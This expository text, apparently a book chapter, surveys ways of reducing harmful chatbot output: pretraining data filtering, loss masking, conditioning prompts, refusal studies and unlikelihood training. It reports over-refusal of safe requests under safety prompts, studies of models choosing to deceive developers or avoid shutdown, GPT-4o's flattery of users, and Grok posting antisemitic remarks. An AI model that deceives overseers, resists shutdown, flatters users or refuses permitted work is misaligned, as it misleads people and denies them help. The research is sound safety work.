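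Ordinary training on the Reddit text produced by far the most toxic output. The original OLMo produced the least, but it was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both versions of SLUNG produced less toxic output than ordinary training and recognised toxicity better. The ranking held after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. However, they scored only the most likely continuation of each prompt, so the results are weak evidence about rare toxic replies.

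The posts added in the 4chan experiment brought slang and new subjects as well as toxicity, so it was unclear which of these mattered. The model trained on only the harmless Reddit sentences was no better at recognising toxicity than the original, which suggests that informal writing alone isn't enough and that the model needs to process toxic text.

The two versions of SLUNG differed in fluency. None of the methods affected perplexity on the general corpus, but the results on harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen before were less even:

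| Training | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|
| Original OLMo, no Reddit text added | 18.78 |
| Harmless Reddit sentences only | 17.19 |
| All the Reddit text, ordinary training | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 17.91 |

Unlikelihood training improved on the original model only about half as much as masking did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general, including harmless posts, and recommend masking where this side effect matters. In single runs with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, models trained with masking got better at recognizing toxic text as the amount increased, while their toxic output rose much less than under ordinary training.

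A model therefore needs to see some offensive text to recognise it well, but it doesn't have to be trained to write it. The researchers didn't test whether SLUNG also makes a model easier to steer, as training on 4chan data had.

Masking is less suitable for hazardous knowledge, because the model can still learn about a subject from the text around the masked terms. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the largest model trained with masking needed less than a quarter as much text to relearn medicine as the model trained with the terms removed entirely.

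### Why hazardous knowledge is different

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, obtained the most durable results from filtering so far. They pretrained models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about a hazardous area of biology. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to rate each answer separately, and their scores on general tests did not fall noticeably. These same models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing material. Training on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after pretraining.

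Filtering for general harmfulness has given worse results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They then trained every model to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

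| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The table is weak evidence for that. The first two rows differ by only five percentage points, and keeping only the safest text also removes many facts and styles of writing. The larger improvements came from adding text about how to behave, so they don't show that a model needs raw offensive text.

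O'Brien and colleagues speculate about the reason for the contrast. Knowledge of a technical subject is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a model that never sees that part won't have it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are behavioral tendencies that don't depend on precise facts, and a model can acquire them from many kinds of text. The researchers think some exposure may help a model avoid these tendencies, as Li and colleagues found.

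Rathi and Radford add a reason why refusals are easier to teach when the knowledge is missing. A model without medical training text can learn to refuse medical questions by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That doesn't work for insults, which are mostly made of familiar words. The shortcut is also coarse, since their filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model could, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A chatbot that should explain insults without using them needs a finer distinction, between explaining an insult and insulting someone with it.

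But removing text can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out most discussion of AI systems before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. They asked each model what an AI assistant would do in various situations, such as when it could deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. The unfiltered model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the filtered one 31%. Adding invented stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, reduced the rate to 9%.

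Another of their models was trained on extra examples of bad behaviour instead, and chose the bad option 51% of the time. Once every model had received the same safety training, however, it did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure makes a behaviour easier to correct later. Removing data can change how a model tends to behave, but adding examples of good behaviour may change it more.

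### Phone numbers, slurs and jokes

Many failures involve both what a model knows and how it behaves. A developer can separate the two by asking whether the model could still produce the harmful output from the training text left after deletion.

A model that has never seen a stranger's phone number cannot produce it, except by a lucky guess. It also doesn't need to see that number to learn that phone numbers are private. Deleting every copy is therefore a good repair, and Reflection removed sensitive personal information from all of Beam's pretraining data. But most of the phone numbers that DeepMind's chatbot gave were not in its training data. The chatbot had apparently made them up, and some may have belonged to real people. Deleting private numbers does not prevent this, because a model can learn from any business directory to answer a request for a number with a plausible string of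 digits.

Masking protects private facts less well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on texts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. When asked about the authors, the model used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It still answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28.2%. This is a good result if only the name has to stay out of the output, but the model would still have learned other private information in the text, such as a person's illness. To protect that too, the developer would have to mask it and then check that the model couldn't infer it from the rest of the text.

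A model that has never seen a slur will rarely write it, but will also be worse at recognising it when a user writes it. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compares programs trained to remove insults from text. The best one, which left the fewest insults in the test texts, had learned from human-labelled data with 390 different insults, more than any of the model-written training sets contained.

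*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that deleting every page that contains a slur also removes pages that discuss the word without using it against anyone. The model could still demean the same people in ordinary words. Masking the slur seems better, since the model can learn from the surrounding text what the word means and whom it hurts. Masking would probably have a drawback, though. If masked slurs behave like the masked names, the model may fail to give the word when a historian asks for it.

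The joke about the dyslexic man is partly memorised. Deleting every copy from Gopher's training data would probably stop the chatbot from reciting it. Reflection similarly removes duplicates and near-duplicates from its corpus to reduce memorisation. But a chatbot that has learned how jokes work and that some people have dyslexia can make up another joke mocking them.

Rewriting offensive jokes is unlikely to help much. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes having a model rewrite 4chan posts to remove the toxicity but keep any useful facts. A joke usually contains few facts worth keeping, and it may not work as a joke once the offensive part is removed. A developer who wants the chatbot to recognise such jokes could keep one copy of each in the training data and mask the loss on it. The chatbot would still need a prompt or further training to steer it towards jokes that don't mock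 people for a disability.

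## Conditioning the model with a prompt

A conditioning prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message to steer the reply. It leaves the weights alone, so a developer can write one in an afternoon and withdraw it in a minute. It works because a language model computes each token's probability from all the text that comes before it. With a prompt c and a user's message x, the probability of a reply with n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, is

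p(y₁ | c, x) × p(y₂ | c, x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so it can influence every word of the reply. But every factor also includes the user's message and any earlier turns of the conversation, which may counteract the prompt. A prompt can make an insult a thousand times less likely, but it can't rule the insult out, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

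### Instructions, examples and control tokens

An instruction such as "Be respectful" describes the behaviour the developer wants. For a model with only pretraining, the instruction is just the beginning of a document, and it helps to the extent that polite text tended to come after such sentences in the training data. Models with instruction tuning follow instructions much more reliably.

An example dialogue demonstrates the behaviour, and the model continues the pattern. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, used example texts to steer GPT-2 models. Before choosing each token, they ran the model three times: on the text so far, on the same text preceded by polite sentences, and on the same text preceded by racist, sexist and vulgar ones. If these runs give a token the probabilities p, p⁺ and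 p⁻, its new probability is proportional to

p × (p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻))^ω

where ω sets the strength of the steering. Take the earlier example of "Hello, you old", with "idiot" at 0.6, "fool" at 0.3 and "friend" at 0.1. The polite examples change these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the vulgar ones to 0.7, 0.28 and 0.02. With ω at 1, the chance of an insult falls from 90% to 73%, and with ω at 3 it falls to 24%. Blocking "idiot" alone left it at 75%.

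A control token is a label whose meaning the model learned in training. In conditional training, the developer runs a harm classifier over the training text and puts one marker before each acceptable passage and another before each unacceptable one. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, each after its own marker. When the model is in use, the software always starts with the "acceptable" marker. If training works perfectly, Bayes' rule gives the result:

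p(text | acceptable) = p(acceptable | text) × p(text) / p(acceptable)

In the same example, suppose the classifier had accepted 5% of the passages with "idiot", 30% of those with "fool" and 99% of those with "friend". After the "acceptable" marker, the three words would have probabilities of 14%, 41% and 45%. The chance of an insult is still 55%, mostly because the classifier accepted too many passages with "fool". A model trained with control tokens therefore reproduces the classifier's mistakes. Conditional training also requires training the model, and the software has to remove the "unacceptable" marker from users' messages, or anyone could get the bad text by typing the marker. Unlike data filtering, conditional training lets the model learn from offensive text. A later experiment compared it with filtering and unlikelihood training.

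An example text can be compressed into something close to a control token. Because their examples were long, Wingate and colleagues trained a short series of artificial tokens to have the same effect on the model's predictions. Heavy compression lost a text's details but kept its general character. To their surprise, a single artificial token reduced toxicity more than the full examples did, and the output was often more fluent.

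### What Gopher's prompt did

The prompt that turned Gopher into a chatbot described it as polite, inclusive and always truthful. It then gave thirteen exchanges, written by hand, in which Gopher declines to compare two presidents, asks the user to rephrase a string of random letters, completes "Man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", and recommends seeing a doctor about a tingling leg.

Rae and colleagues found good evidence that the prompt affected toxicity. Among models without the prompt, larger ones wrote more toxic continuations of toxic text. With the prompt, toxicity fell slightly as the models grew, except in reply to the most toxic questions. The researchers suggest that larger models follow the prompt better. The tests differed, since the models without the prompt continued fragments of text and the prompted ones answered questions, but researchers at Anthropic had found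 a similar pattern with a different model.

The prompt could not give Gopher knowledge that it lacked. Although the prompt described it as truthful, the chatbot said that e^(iπ) + 1 equals 2 (the correct value is 0) and named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open. It replied "No" when asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers.

Some replies mentioned a rule from the prompt and then broke it. One began "[Ignoring your request to not discuss political, social, and religious issues.]" and went on to talk about sex. In another, the chatbot said it should avoid opinions on such issues, then questioned Elon Musk's ethics. People in stories and forum posts often announce a rule just before breaking it, so a model trained to predict text may be more likely to break a rule after stating it.

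The prompt may also have made the chatbot unfair. Perez and colleagues wrote questions with a placeholder for the name of a group, such as "Why are GROUP people scum?", and filled it with 918 groups. When the question was about Japanese-Americans, the chatbot called it disrespectful and praised them. When it was about conservative Christians, the chatbot answered that they often deny climate change. Overall, it spoke well of Jains, Sufi Muslims and "people with strong moral values", and was much more often offensive about white men and cis white women. The researchers suggest that the prompt led it to favour minority groups whose values matched those in the prompt. They propose adding an example dialogue in which the chatbot discusses a majority group and a minority group with equal respect.

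That explanation is plausible, but Perez and colleagues did not ask the same questions with a different prompt, so the training data or the harm classifier could have produced some of the pattern. A developer could easily test this by comparing the original prompt with one that omits the word "inclusive", one that adds the balancing example, and one that adds an unrelated example of the same length. The test should include groups that the balancing example doesn't mention. If an example about white men and Jains improves only the replies about those groups, the developer would need hundreds more examples.

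Adding examples to a prompt can also weaken the effect of earlier ones. Wingate and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the sentence "I thought the movie was" after different example texts. A text full of negative remarks raised the share of negative completions from 20% to 92%. After a text about cats, 60% of completions mentioned cats. With both texts in place, 65% of completions were negative and 50% mentioned cats. Larger models are probably better at meeting several aims at once, but a developer who adds a balancing example to Gopher's prompt should still check that the old failures haven't come back.

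### Eight kinds of system prompt and 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the largest of these tests of what a system prompt does to refusals. They wrote 72 short prompts in eight families. Each family gave the model a different priority:

- answer directly
- refuse unsafe requests
- ask about unclear requests
- rely on evidence
- follow the higher-ranking instruction when instructions conflict
- treat quoted text as data rather than as instructions
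- offer safe help in place of dangerous help
- analyse or translate harmful text without acting on it

Each family had prompts at three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, one vague prompt was "Be safety-first when responding." Explicit prompts stated what to refuse, and the most detailed prompts also stated what to do in doubtful cases and warned against refusing harmless analysis.

The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under every prompt. They calculated discriminability (d'), which measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and the response criterion (c), which is lower when a model refuses more readily. They then measured the size of each factor's effect using partial eta squared, which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The values in a column therefore needn't add up to one.

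| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Changing the prompt mostly affected how readily the models refused. Average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering to 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. For a model with a d' of 2.4, this drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

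Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the most detailed. Average d' rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be due to chance. Clearer prompts therefore made models more cautious but not noticeably better at judging requests. The choice of model mattered far more than either feature of the prompt.

The study's samples for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tiny, but the conclusion holds without them, with prompt family scoring 0.063 for d' and 0.360 for c. The labels are a bigger concern. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies without seeing the requests. When one person relabelled 105 replies, the person and the model agreed on 69%. They agreed on 18 of the 21 replies the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 the person called safe help.

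A clarifying question also counts as a non-refusal, so asking one in response to a dangerous request lowers a model's d', even though the question reveals nothing harmful. This may partly explain why the prompts that asked for clarification or evidence had the lowest average d', at 2.28 and 2.25, compared with 2.46 for the prompts that favoured answering.

All these prompts were at most a few sentences long. Deployed system prompts can run to many pages, and a longer prompt with examples might help a model make finer distinctions. The effect of a prompt may also depend on the model. In the XSTest experiments, a safety prompt raised d' for the small Mistral model but not for Llama 2, which already refused far more readily without a prompt and so may have had less to gain.

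### A long safety prompt compared with fine-tuning

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tested a much longer prompt. They wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests in a way that helps someone in distress, so they wrote instructions for five subjects: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. The prompt sets out a four-part reply, lists helplines, gives two example replies for each subject, and instructs the model to treat educational questions as ordinary ones. They also fine-tuned a copy of the same model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on about 7,000 replies in this style.

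The table shows how often each version refused the 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions in XSTest, counting partial refusals as refusals. The values of d' and c follow from these rates. The generic prompt was "You are a helpful assistant".

| Version | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Original model, generic prompt | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
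| Original model, safety prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Fine-tuned model, no prompt | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Fine-tuned model, safety prompt | 26.5% | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The long safety prompt seems to improve d' slightly compared with no prompt, from 1.34 to 1.50. With 450 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance, and the five-word generic prompt did just as well. The long prompt did make the model more likely to refuse. Refusals of safe questions nearly doubled, even though the prompt included an instruction meant to prevent that.

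On SORRY-Bench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the model complied with 13.6% of requests under the safety prompt and 13.2% under the generic one. The safety prompt helped only when the researchers reworded the requests, for instance by adding persuasive arguments or translating them into other languages. It reduced average compliance with these versions from 25.4% to 19.0%.

The prompt did improve the content of the refusals, which was its main purpose and which a count of refusals does not measure. On 500 new requests about the five subjects, the share of replies that referred the user to outside help rose from 64.8% to 95.2%, according to a judge model, and the replies also became more relevant. Accuracy fell by five percentage points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but did not fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

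The fine-tuned model's results are harder to interpret. It complied with none of the SORRY-Bench requests but refused only 17% of the unsafe questions in XSTest. Barmina and colleagues conclude that its training didn't carry over to questions outside the five subjects, but that doesn't fit well with its perfect score on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm. The tests also used different judges. The SORRY-Bench judge decided whether a reply fulfilled the request and the XSTest judge decided whether it was a refusal, so a sympathetic message with a helpline number might count as neither. Reading a sample of the XSTest replies would show whether the model had helped with the unsafe requests.

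On the five subjects, the fine-tuned model refused almost everything, with or without the safety prompt. But its replies were less relevant than the original model's, and it sometimes treated victims or witnesses of violence as if they were planning it. The prompted model adapted better to the situation, probably because it had the instructions in its context and had not been trained thousands of times on one template.

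### Whether naming a forbidden word backfires

Many system prompts list things to avoid, which usually requires naming them. The unwanted words then become part of the text the model uses to compute its probabilities.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot, used a word it had been told to avoid. The experiment took 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and added an instruction like 'Do not use the word "Paris" anywhere in your answer.' Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the word without this instruction. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when that probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

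The instruction often failed, but it usually helped when the model was likely to use the word. Based on Rana's averages, it cut the probability of the most likely words by about 56 percentage points. For the least likely words, the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. The probability fell slightly for most prompts in this group, but in the few where the model went on to use the word, naming it had raised its probability by an average of 41 points.

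This is weaker evidence of a danger than it looks, because Rana chose each forbidden word for being the natural answer. If the model gave the word a low probability, it may not have found that answer until the instruction supplied it. Naming an insult in a system prompt doesn't supply a missing answer in this way. The instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of all failures. In the rest, it lowered the probability too little or not at all.

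Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a more general rebound. They gave nine open models a topic, the instruction "do not mention X" and up to 1,024 tokens of other text, then measured the probability of X. In most models, X was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. However, any recent mention of a word tends to make it more likely, and the experiment did not test prompts that mentioned X without forbidding it. Several models, including GPT-2, had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 OpenAI model that had been, showed little or no rebound.

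A cautious developer can describe the wanted behaviour without naming the unwanted words. For example, the prompt "Speak to the user politely" covers all insults without mentioning any. If a particular word must never appear, filtering the output is more dependable, and Rana recommends it for words the model is very likely to use.

### Fading over a long conversation

Attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text, divides a fixed total of weight among all the tokens so far. If it divided the weight evenly, a 200-token prompt would get half of it in a 400-token conversation and 2.5% in an 8,000-token one. In real models some tokens get much more weight than others, so the prompt's share doesn't decline this simply, but researchers often suggest the decline as a reason why instructions have less effect as a conversation grows.

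*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models drift from their original instructions over a conversation. A 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds, and a 2026 study found that several kinds of model complied less and less as conversations got longer. The user's messages may add to the problem, because training on human preferences can reward a model for agreeing with the user.

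Labels that a model has learned in training also lose their effect over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a model trained to follow a line naming the desired attribute of its reply. When this line appeared only in the first turn, the model lost the attribute from the second turn on, and its score had fallen to 0.12 by the tenth. A method that steered the model's internal activity at every token still scored 0.75 in the tenth turn. After training on long texts, it scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. In a long chat, the software should therefore repeat a control token before every reply.

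In the experiments in *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off rather than growing without limit, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. This can happen if each turn keeps a share a of the existing drift and adds a new amount b, because drift then settles at b / (1 − a). For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 1, drift settles at 5, and a reminder that halves b would lower that to 2.5.

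These studies measured whether models kept to a role, a style or a task. A rule against insults might last longer because safety training supports it. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher had no such training, and its replies became more offensive over the course of hostile conversations. Each insult stayed in the text as an example of how Gopher talks, closer to the next reply than the polite examples in the prompt. Repeating the developer's instructions helps, but removing the offensive turns or ending the conversation deals with the problem more directly.

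### Emergency repairs at OpenAI and xAI

Companies have changed prompts to deal with public failures within hours. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, the company said it had changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce much of the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

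The new prompt was only a stopgap. OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The cause was therefore in the model's weights, which a prompt cannot change. The company gave no figures for how much the prompt had helped before the old model returned.

A prompt can also cause harmful outputs. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In an apology on July 12, xAI blamed an update that had left outdated instructions in the chatbot's prompt for 16 hours. The company identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. One line described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to match hateful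 posts in the same thread. xAI deleted the instructions and reported that the underlying model had not been at fault.

Removing lines one at a time is the right kind of test, which Perez and colleagues did not run on Gopher's prompt. But xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how often the offensive replies appeared with and without each line. The model's training must also have contributed, since the instructions did not mention Hitler.

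A few days later, xAI also announced a repair to its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found jokes about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt so that Grok would not rely on such sources for its identity and views. Like the prompt, the search results were part of the model's input, and the new instructions had to outweigh them.

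## Unlikelihood training and its cost to fluency

Unlikelihood training changes the model's weights to make selected bad tokens less likely, so it doesn't depend on a prompt that later messages or search results can outweigh. But the same weights produce everything else the model writes, so making one reply less likely can make others worse.

### A penalty for repetition

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced unlikelihood training in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from producing dull, repetitive text. When a model trained with the ordinary loss always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. They blamed the loss, which puts little weight on whether the right token ranks first.

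Their new loss for one position in a text is

−ln p(correct token) − α × (sum of ln(1 − p(bad token)) over all the bad tokens)

The first part is the ordinary loss, and the second is the unlikelihood term, weighted by α. With α at 1, a bad token adds 0.92 to the loss if its probability is 0.6, and only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01.

Welleck and colleagues applied the penalty at two levels. At the token level, the model trains on human-written text, and the penalized tokens at each position are all the earlier tokens except the correct next one. This makes a word that has already occurred less likely to occur again, unless the human writer repeated it. But in this training the model only predicts what follows human-written text, and much of the repetition appears when it continues its own text. At the sequence level, the model therefore writes a continuation, a program marks every token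 in a repeated run of words, and the unlikelihood term lowers the probability of those tokens. The researchers mixed these updates equally with token-level ones. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially, perplexity stayed about the same, and human judges preferred the results to text from nucleus sampling.

The sequence-level version is the natural choice for repairing harmful replies. The model writes a reply, and a person or a classifier checks it for harm, instead of the program that looks for repeats.

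### From repetition to insults

Other researchers were already pushing down offensive replies. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, worked with small chatbots trained on technical support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. They wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and repeated these steps for each one:

1. A search algorithm looks for an input that makes the chatbot give the sentence a high probability, roughly as high as it gives to the words of real replies. If the search succeeds, the sentence counts as a hit.
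2. A negative update lowers the probability of the sentence after that input.
3. An ordinary update on a normal exchange from the training data follows, to preserve the chatbot's other abilities.

The negative update was gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary loss, rather than the unlikelihood term. The researchers also tested a second list of 500 malicious sentences not used in training. In some runs they added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list.

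| Chatbot | Hits, training list | Hits, new list | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical support, original | 16.4% | 12.6% | 59.5 |
| Trained on 500 sentences | 0% | 2.0% | 60.4 |
| Trained on 2,500 sentences | 0.04% | 0% | 62.1 |
| Telephone, original | 27.8% | 27.6% | 42.8 |
| Trained on 500 sentences | 3.8% | 13.4% | 42.9 |
| Trained on 2,500 sentences | 1.3% | 2.6% | 43.5 |
| Subtitles, original | 40.7% | 36.6% | 70.8 |
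| Trained on 500 sentences | 5.8% | 12.2% | 77.9 |
| Trained on 2,500 sentences | 4.8% | 6.0% | 74.1 |

The repair clearly carried over to sentences outside the training list, and paraphrases helped a lot. However, the new sentences closely resembled the training sentences ("you are so stupid" versus "you are stupid"), so the result is good evidence about rewording but little evidence about other kinds of insult. Perplexity rose only slightly for two of the chatbots. For the third it changed erratically, and a run with 1,000 sentences ended with a lower perplexity than the original.

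In 2020, *Don't Say That!*, by Margaret Li and colleagues, extended the unlikelihood loss to dialogue to make inconsistent replies less likely, such as those in which a chatbot contradicts itself. Li's co-authors included five of the six researchers who had introduced the loss.

### How hard each method pushes

Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent both lower the probability of a bad token, but they push hardest at opposite ends of the probability range. If p is the token's probability and a is its logit, then under softmax p changes with a at the rate p(1 − p).

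A bad token's probability p changes with its logit at the rate p(1 − p). The unlikelihood term, −ln(1 − p), changes with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the two rates gives p, which is the size of the downward push on the logit. Gradient ascent minimises ln p, which changes with p at the rate 1/p, so its downward push is 1 − p.

| Probability of the bad token | Push from unlikelihood | Push from gradient ascent |
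|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training therefore pushes a token's probability down less strongly as that probability falls, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing harder. The unlikelihood loss can't fall below zero, but the gradient ascent loss, ln p, falls without limit as p approaches zero, so a model can always reduce it further by making a rare token rarer. If the developer adds an ordinary loss to protect the model's other abilities, the gradient ascent loss can eventually outweigh it.

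Unlikelihood training eases off as an output becomes less likely, which is a drawback when a failure has to be extremely rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a one-in-a-million failure still matters when a chatbot answers billions of messages. They suggest that unlikelihood training may work faster at first but would probably be worse at reducing bad outputs that are already improbable. They therefore chose gradient ascent, but did not test the two methods against each other.

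### Where the probability goes

When one token loses probability, others must gain it. If the bad token has probability b, the unlikelihood term raises the logit of every other token by its own probability times b/(1 − b), so the most likely of the remaining tokens gets the largest increase.

In the earlier example, a model has written "Hello, you old" and gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6, "fool" 0.3 and "friend" 0.1. The developer marks "idiot" as bad and takes one step of size 1 on the logits, using only the unlikelihood term. The logit of "idiot" falls by 0.6, the logit of "fool" rises by 0.3 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.45, and that of "friend" rises by 0.1 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15. Applying softmax to the new logits gives the second row of this table, and the other rows are calculated similarly.

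| | "idiot" | "fool" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One unlikelihood step | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Ten unlikelihood steps | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| One step that also has "friend" as the correct token | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Blocking "idiot" at the output | 0% | 75% | 25% |

After one step, the chance of an insult falls only from 90% to 87%, because "fool" gains most of the probability that "idiot" loses. After ten steps it is 91%, slightly higher than before training. A blocklist keeps "fool" and "friend" at their original ratio of three to one, whereas ten unlikelihood steps raise it to ten to one. The unlikelihood term doesn't specify what the model should write instead, so it favours the alternatives that were already more likely.

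The fourth row shows how much the ordinary part of Welleck and colleagues' loss contributes. In their token-level training, every position came with a correct next token from a human writer. A failure found by red teaming consists only of an input and a bad reply, so somebody would have to write a good one.

Training a real model adjusts weights rather than logits, which can change the outcome in either direction. A model represents "idiot" and "fool" by similar numbers, so an update that makes one less likely may lower the other too. He and Glass's results on new sentences probably depended on this. The calculation shows only the effect of the loss itself, and only a test on held-out failures can show which effect is larger in a particular model.

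A failed experiment by Zhao and colleagues had a similar outcome. They tried reinforcement learning on a batch of bad outputs, scoring each one against the batch's average. Training made any output above that average more likely, even if it was only less bad than the others, so the model soon learned to produce poor replies that weren't quite the worst.

### Which words get the blame

One of the offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot was "you're an idiot, because you are asking an AI". Eight of its nine words are harmless. If the developer applies the penalty to the whole reply, training also makes words like "because", "you" and "are" less likely.

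The form of the unlikelihood loss makes this worse. Suppose the model gave "idiot" a probability of 0.3, and gave "are" a probability of 0.9 after "because you". The downward push on a token's logit equals the token's probability, so "are" is pushed down three times as hard as the insult. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, derives the same gradient and observes that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and parts of set phrases. The loss therefore pushes hardest on the words that hold sentences together, which can damage fluency. The paper describes the result as an explosion of the gradient, but by its own formula the push on a logit can't exceed 1 for a penalty of ordinary weight. The problem is therefore less the size of the push than which tokens receive most of it.

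Ordinary training does little at first to offset the penalty on such words. It pushes the correct token up by 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, while the penalty pushes it down by p. For a word at 0.9, the upward push is only 0.1 and the downward push is 0.9. If both updates were equally common in the same context, they would balance at a probability of 50%, even for a word that the model should be almost sure of.

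Gradient ascent starts out better here, with a push of 0.1 on "are" and 0.7 on "idiot". But the push on "are" grows as the word becomes less likely, and frequent words are pushed down repeatedly because they appear in many replies. He and Glass noticed that common words in their malicious sentences had become improbable even in normal conversation. They therefore exempted "you", "I", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the token that ends a sentence, so in "I hate you" only "hate" received a negative update. Exempting the end token is sensible in any such scheme, because penalizing it in insults might teach the model not to end its replies.

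A fixed list of exempt words suits short, crude insults. For longer replies, Pei and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to tokens when given only the question and when also given a prompt that encourages mistakes, such as an instruction to act as a student with a particular bad habit. They penalize each token in proportion to how much the bad prompt raised its probability, and apply no penalty if the prompt did not raise it. In a version for insults, a rude prompt might raise the probability of "idiot" from 0.2 to 0.7, for a penalty weight of 0.5, and leave "are" at 0.9, for a weight of zero.

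They also replaced −ln(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p). The gradient with respect to the logit is then p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which is greatest when p is about two thirds and falls almost to zero when p is close to 1.

The full method raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven sets of mathematics problems by 7.5 percentage points. It included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the researchers removed that penalty, training collapsed after about 120 steps, even with the other safeguards in place. The selection of tokens was also far from perfect, since words that only affected style still received, on average, 2.6 to 3.5 times the weight of words that carried the mathematics. Other weighting methods did worse.

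Replacing the prompt for mistakes with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage gave competitive scores, so the method's gain may have little to do with identifying particular errors. Pei and colleagues did not test harmful text, where it matters a great deal that the penalty falls on the right words.

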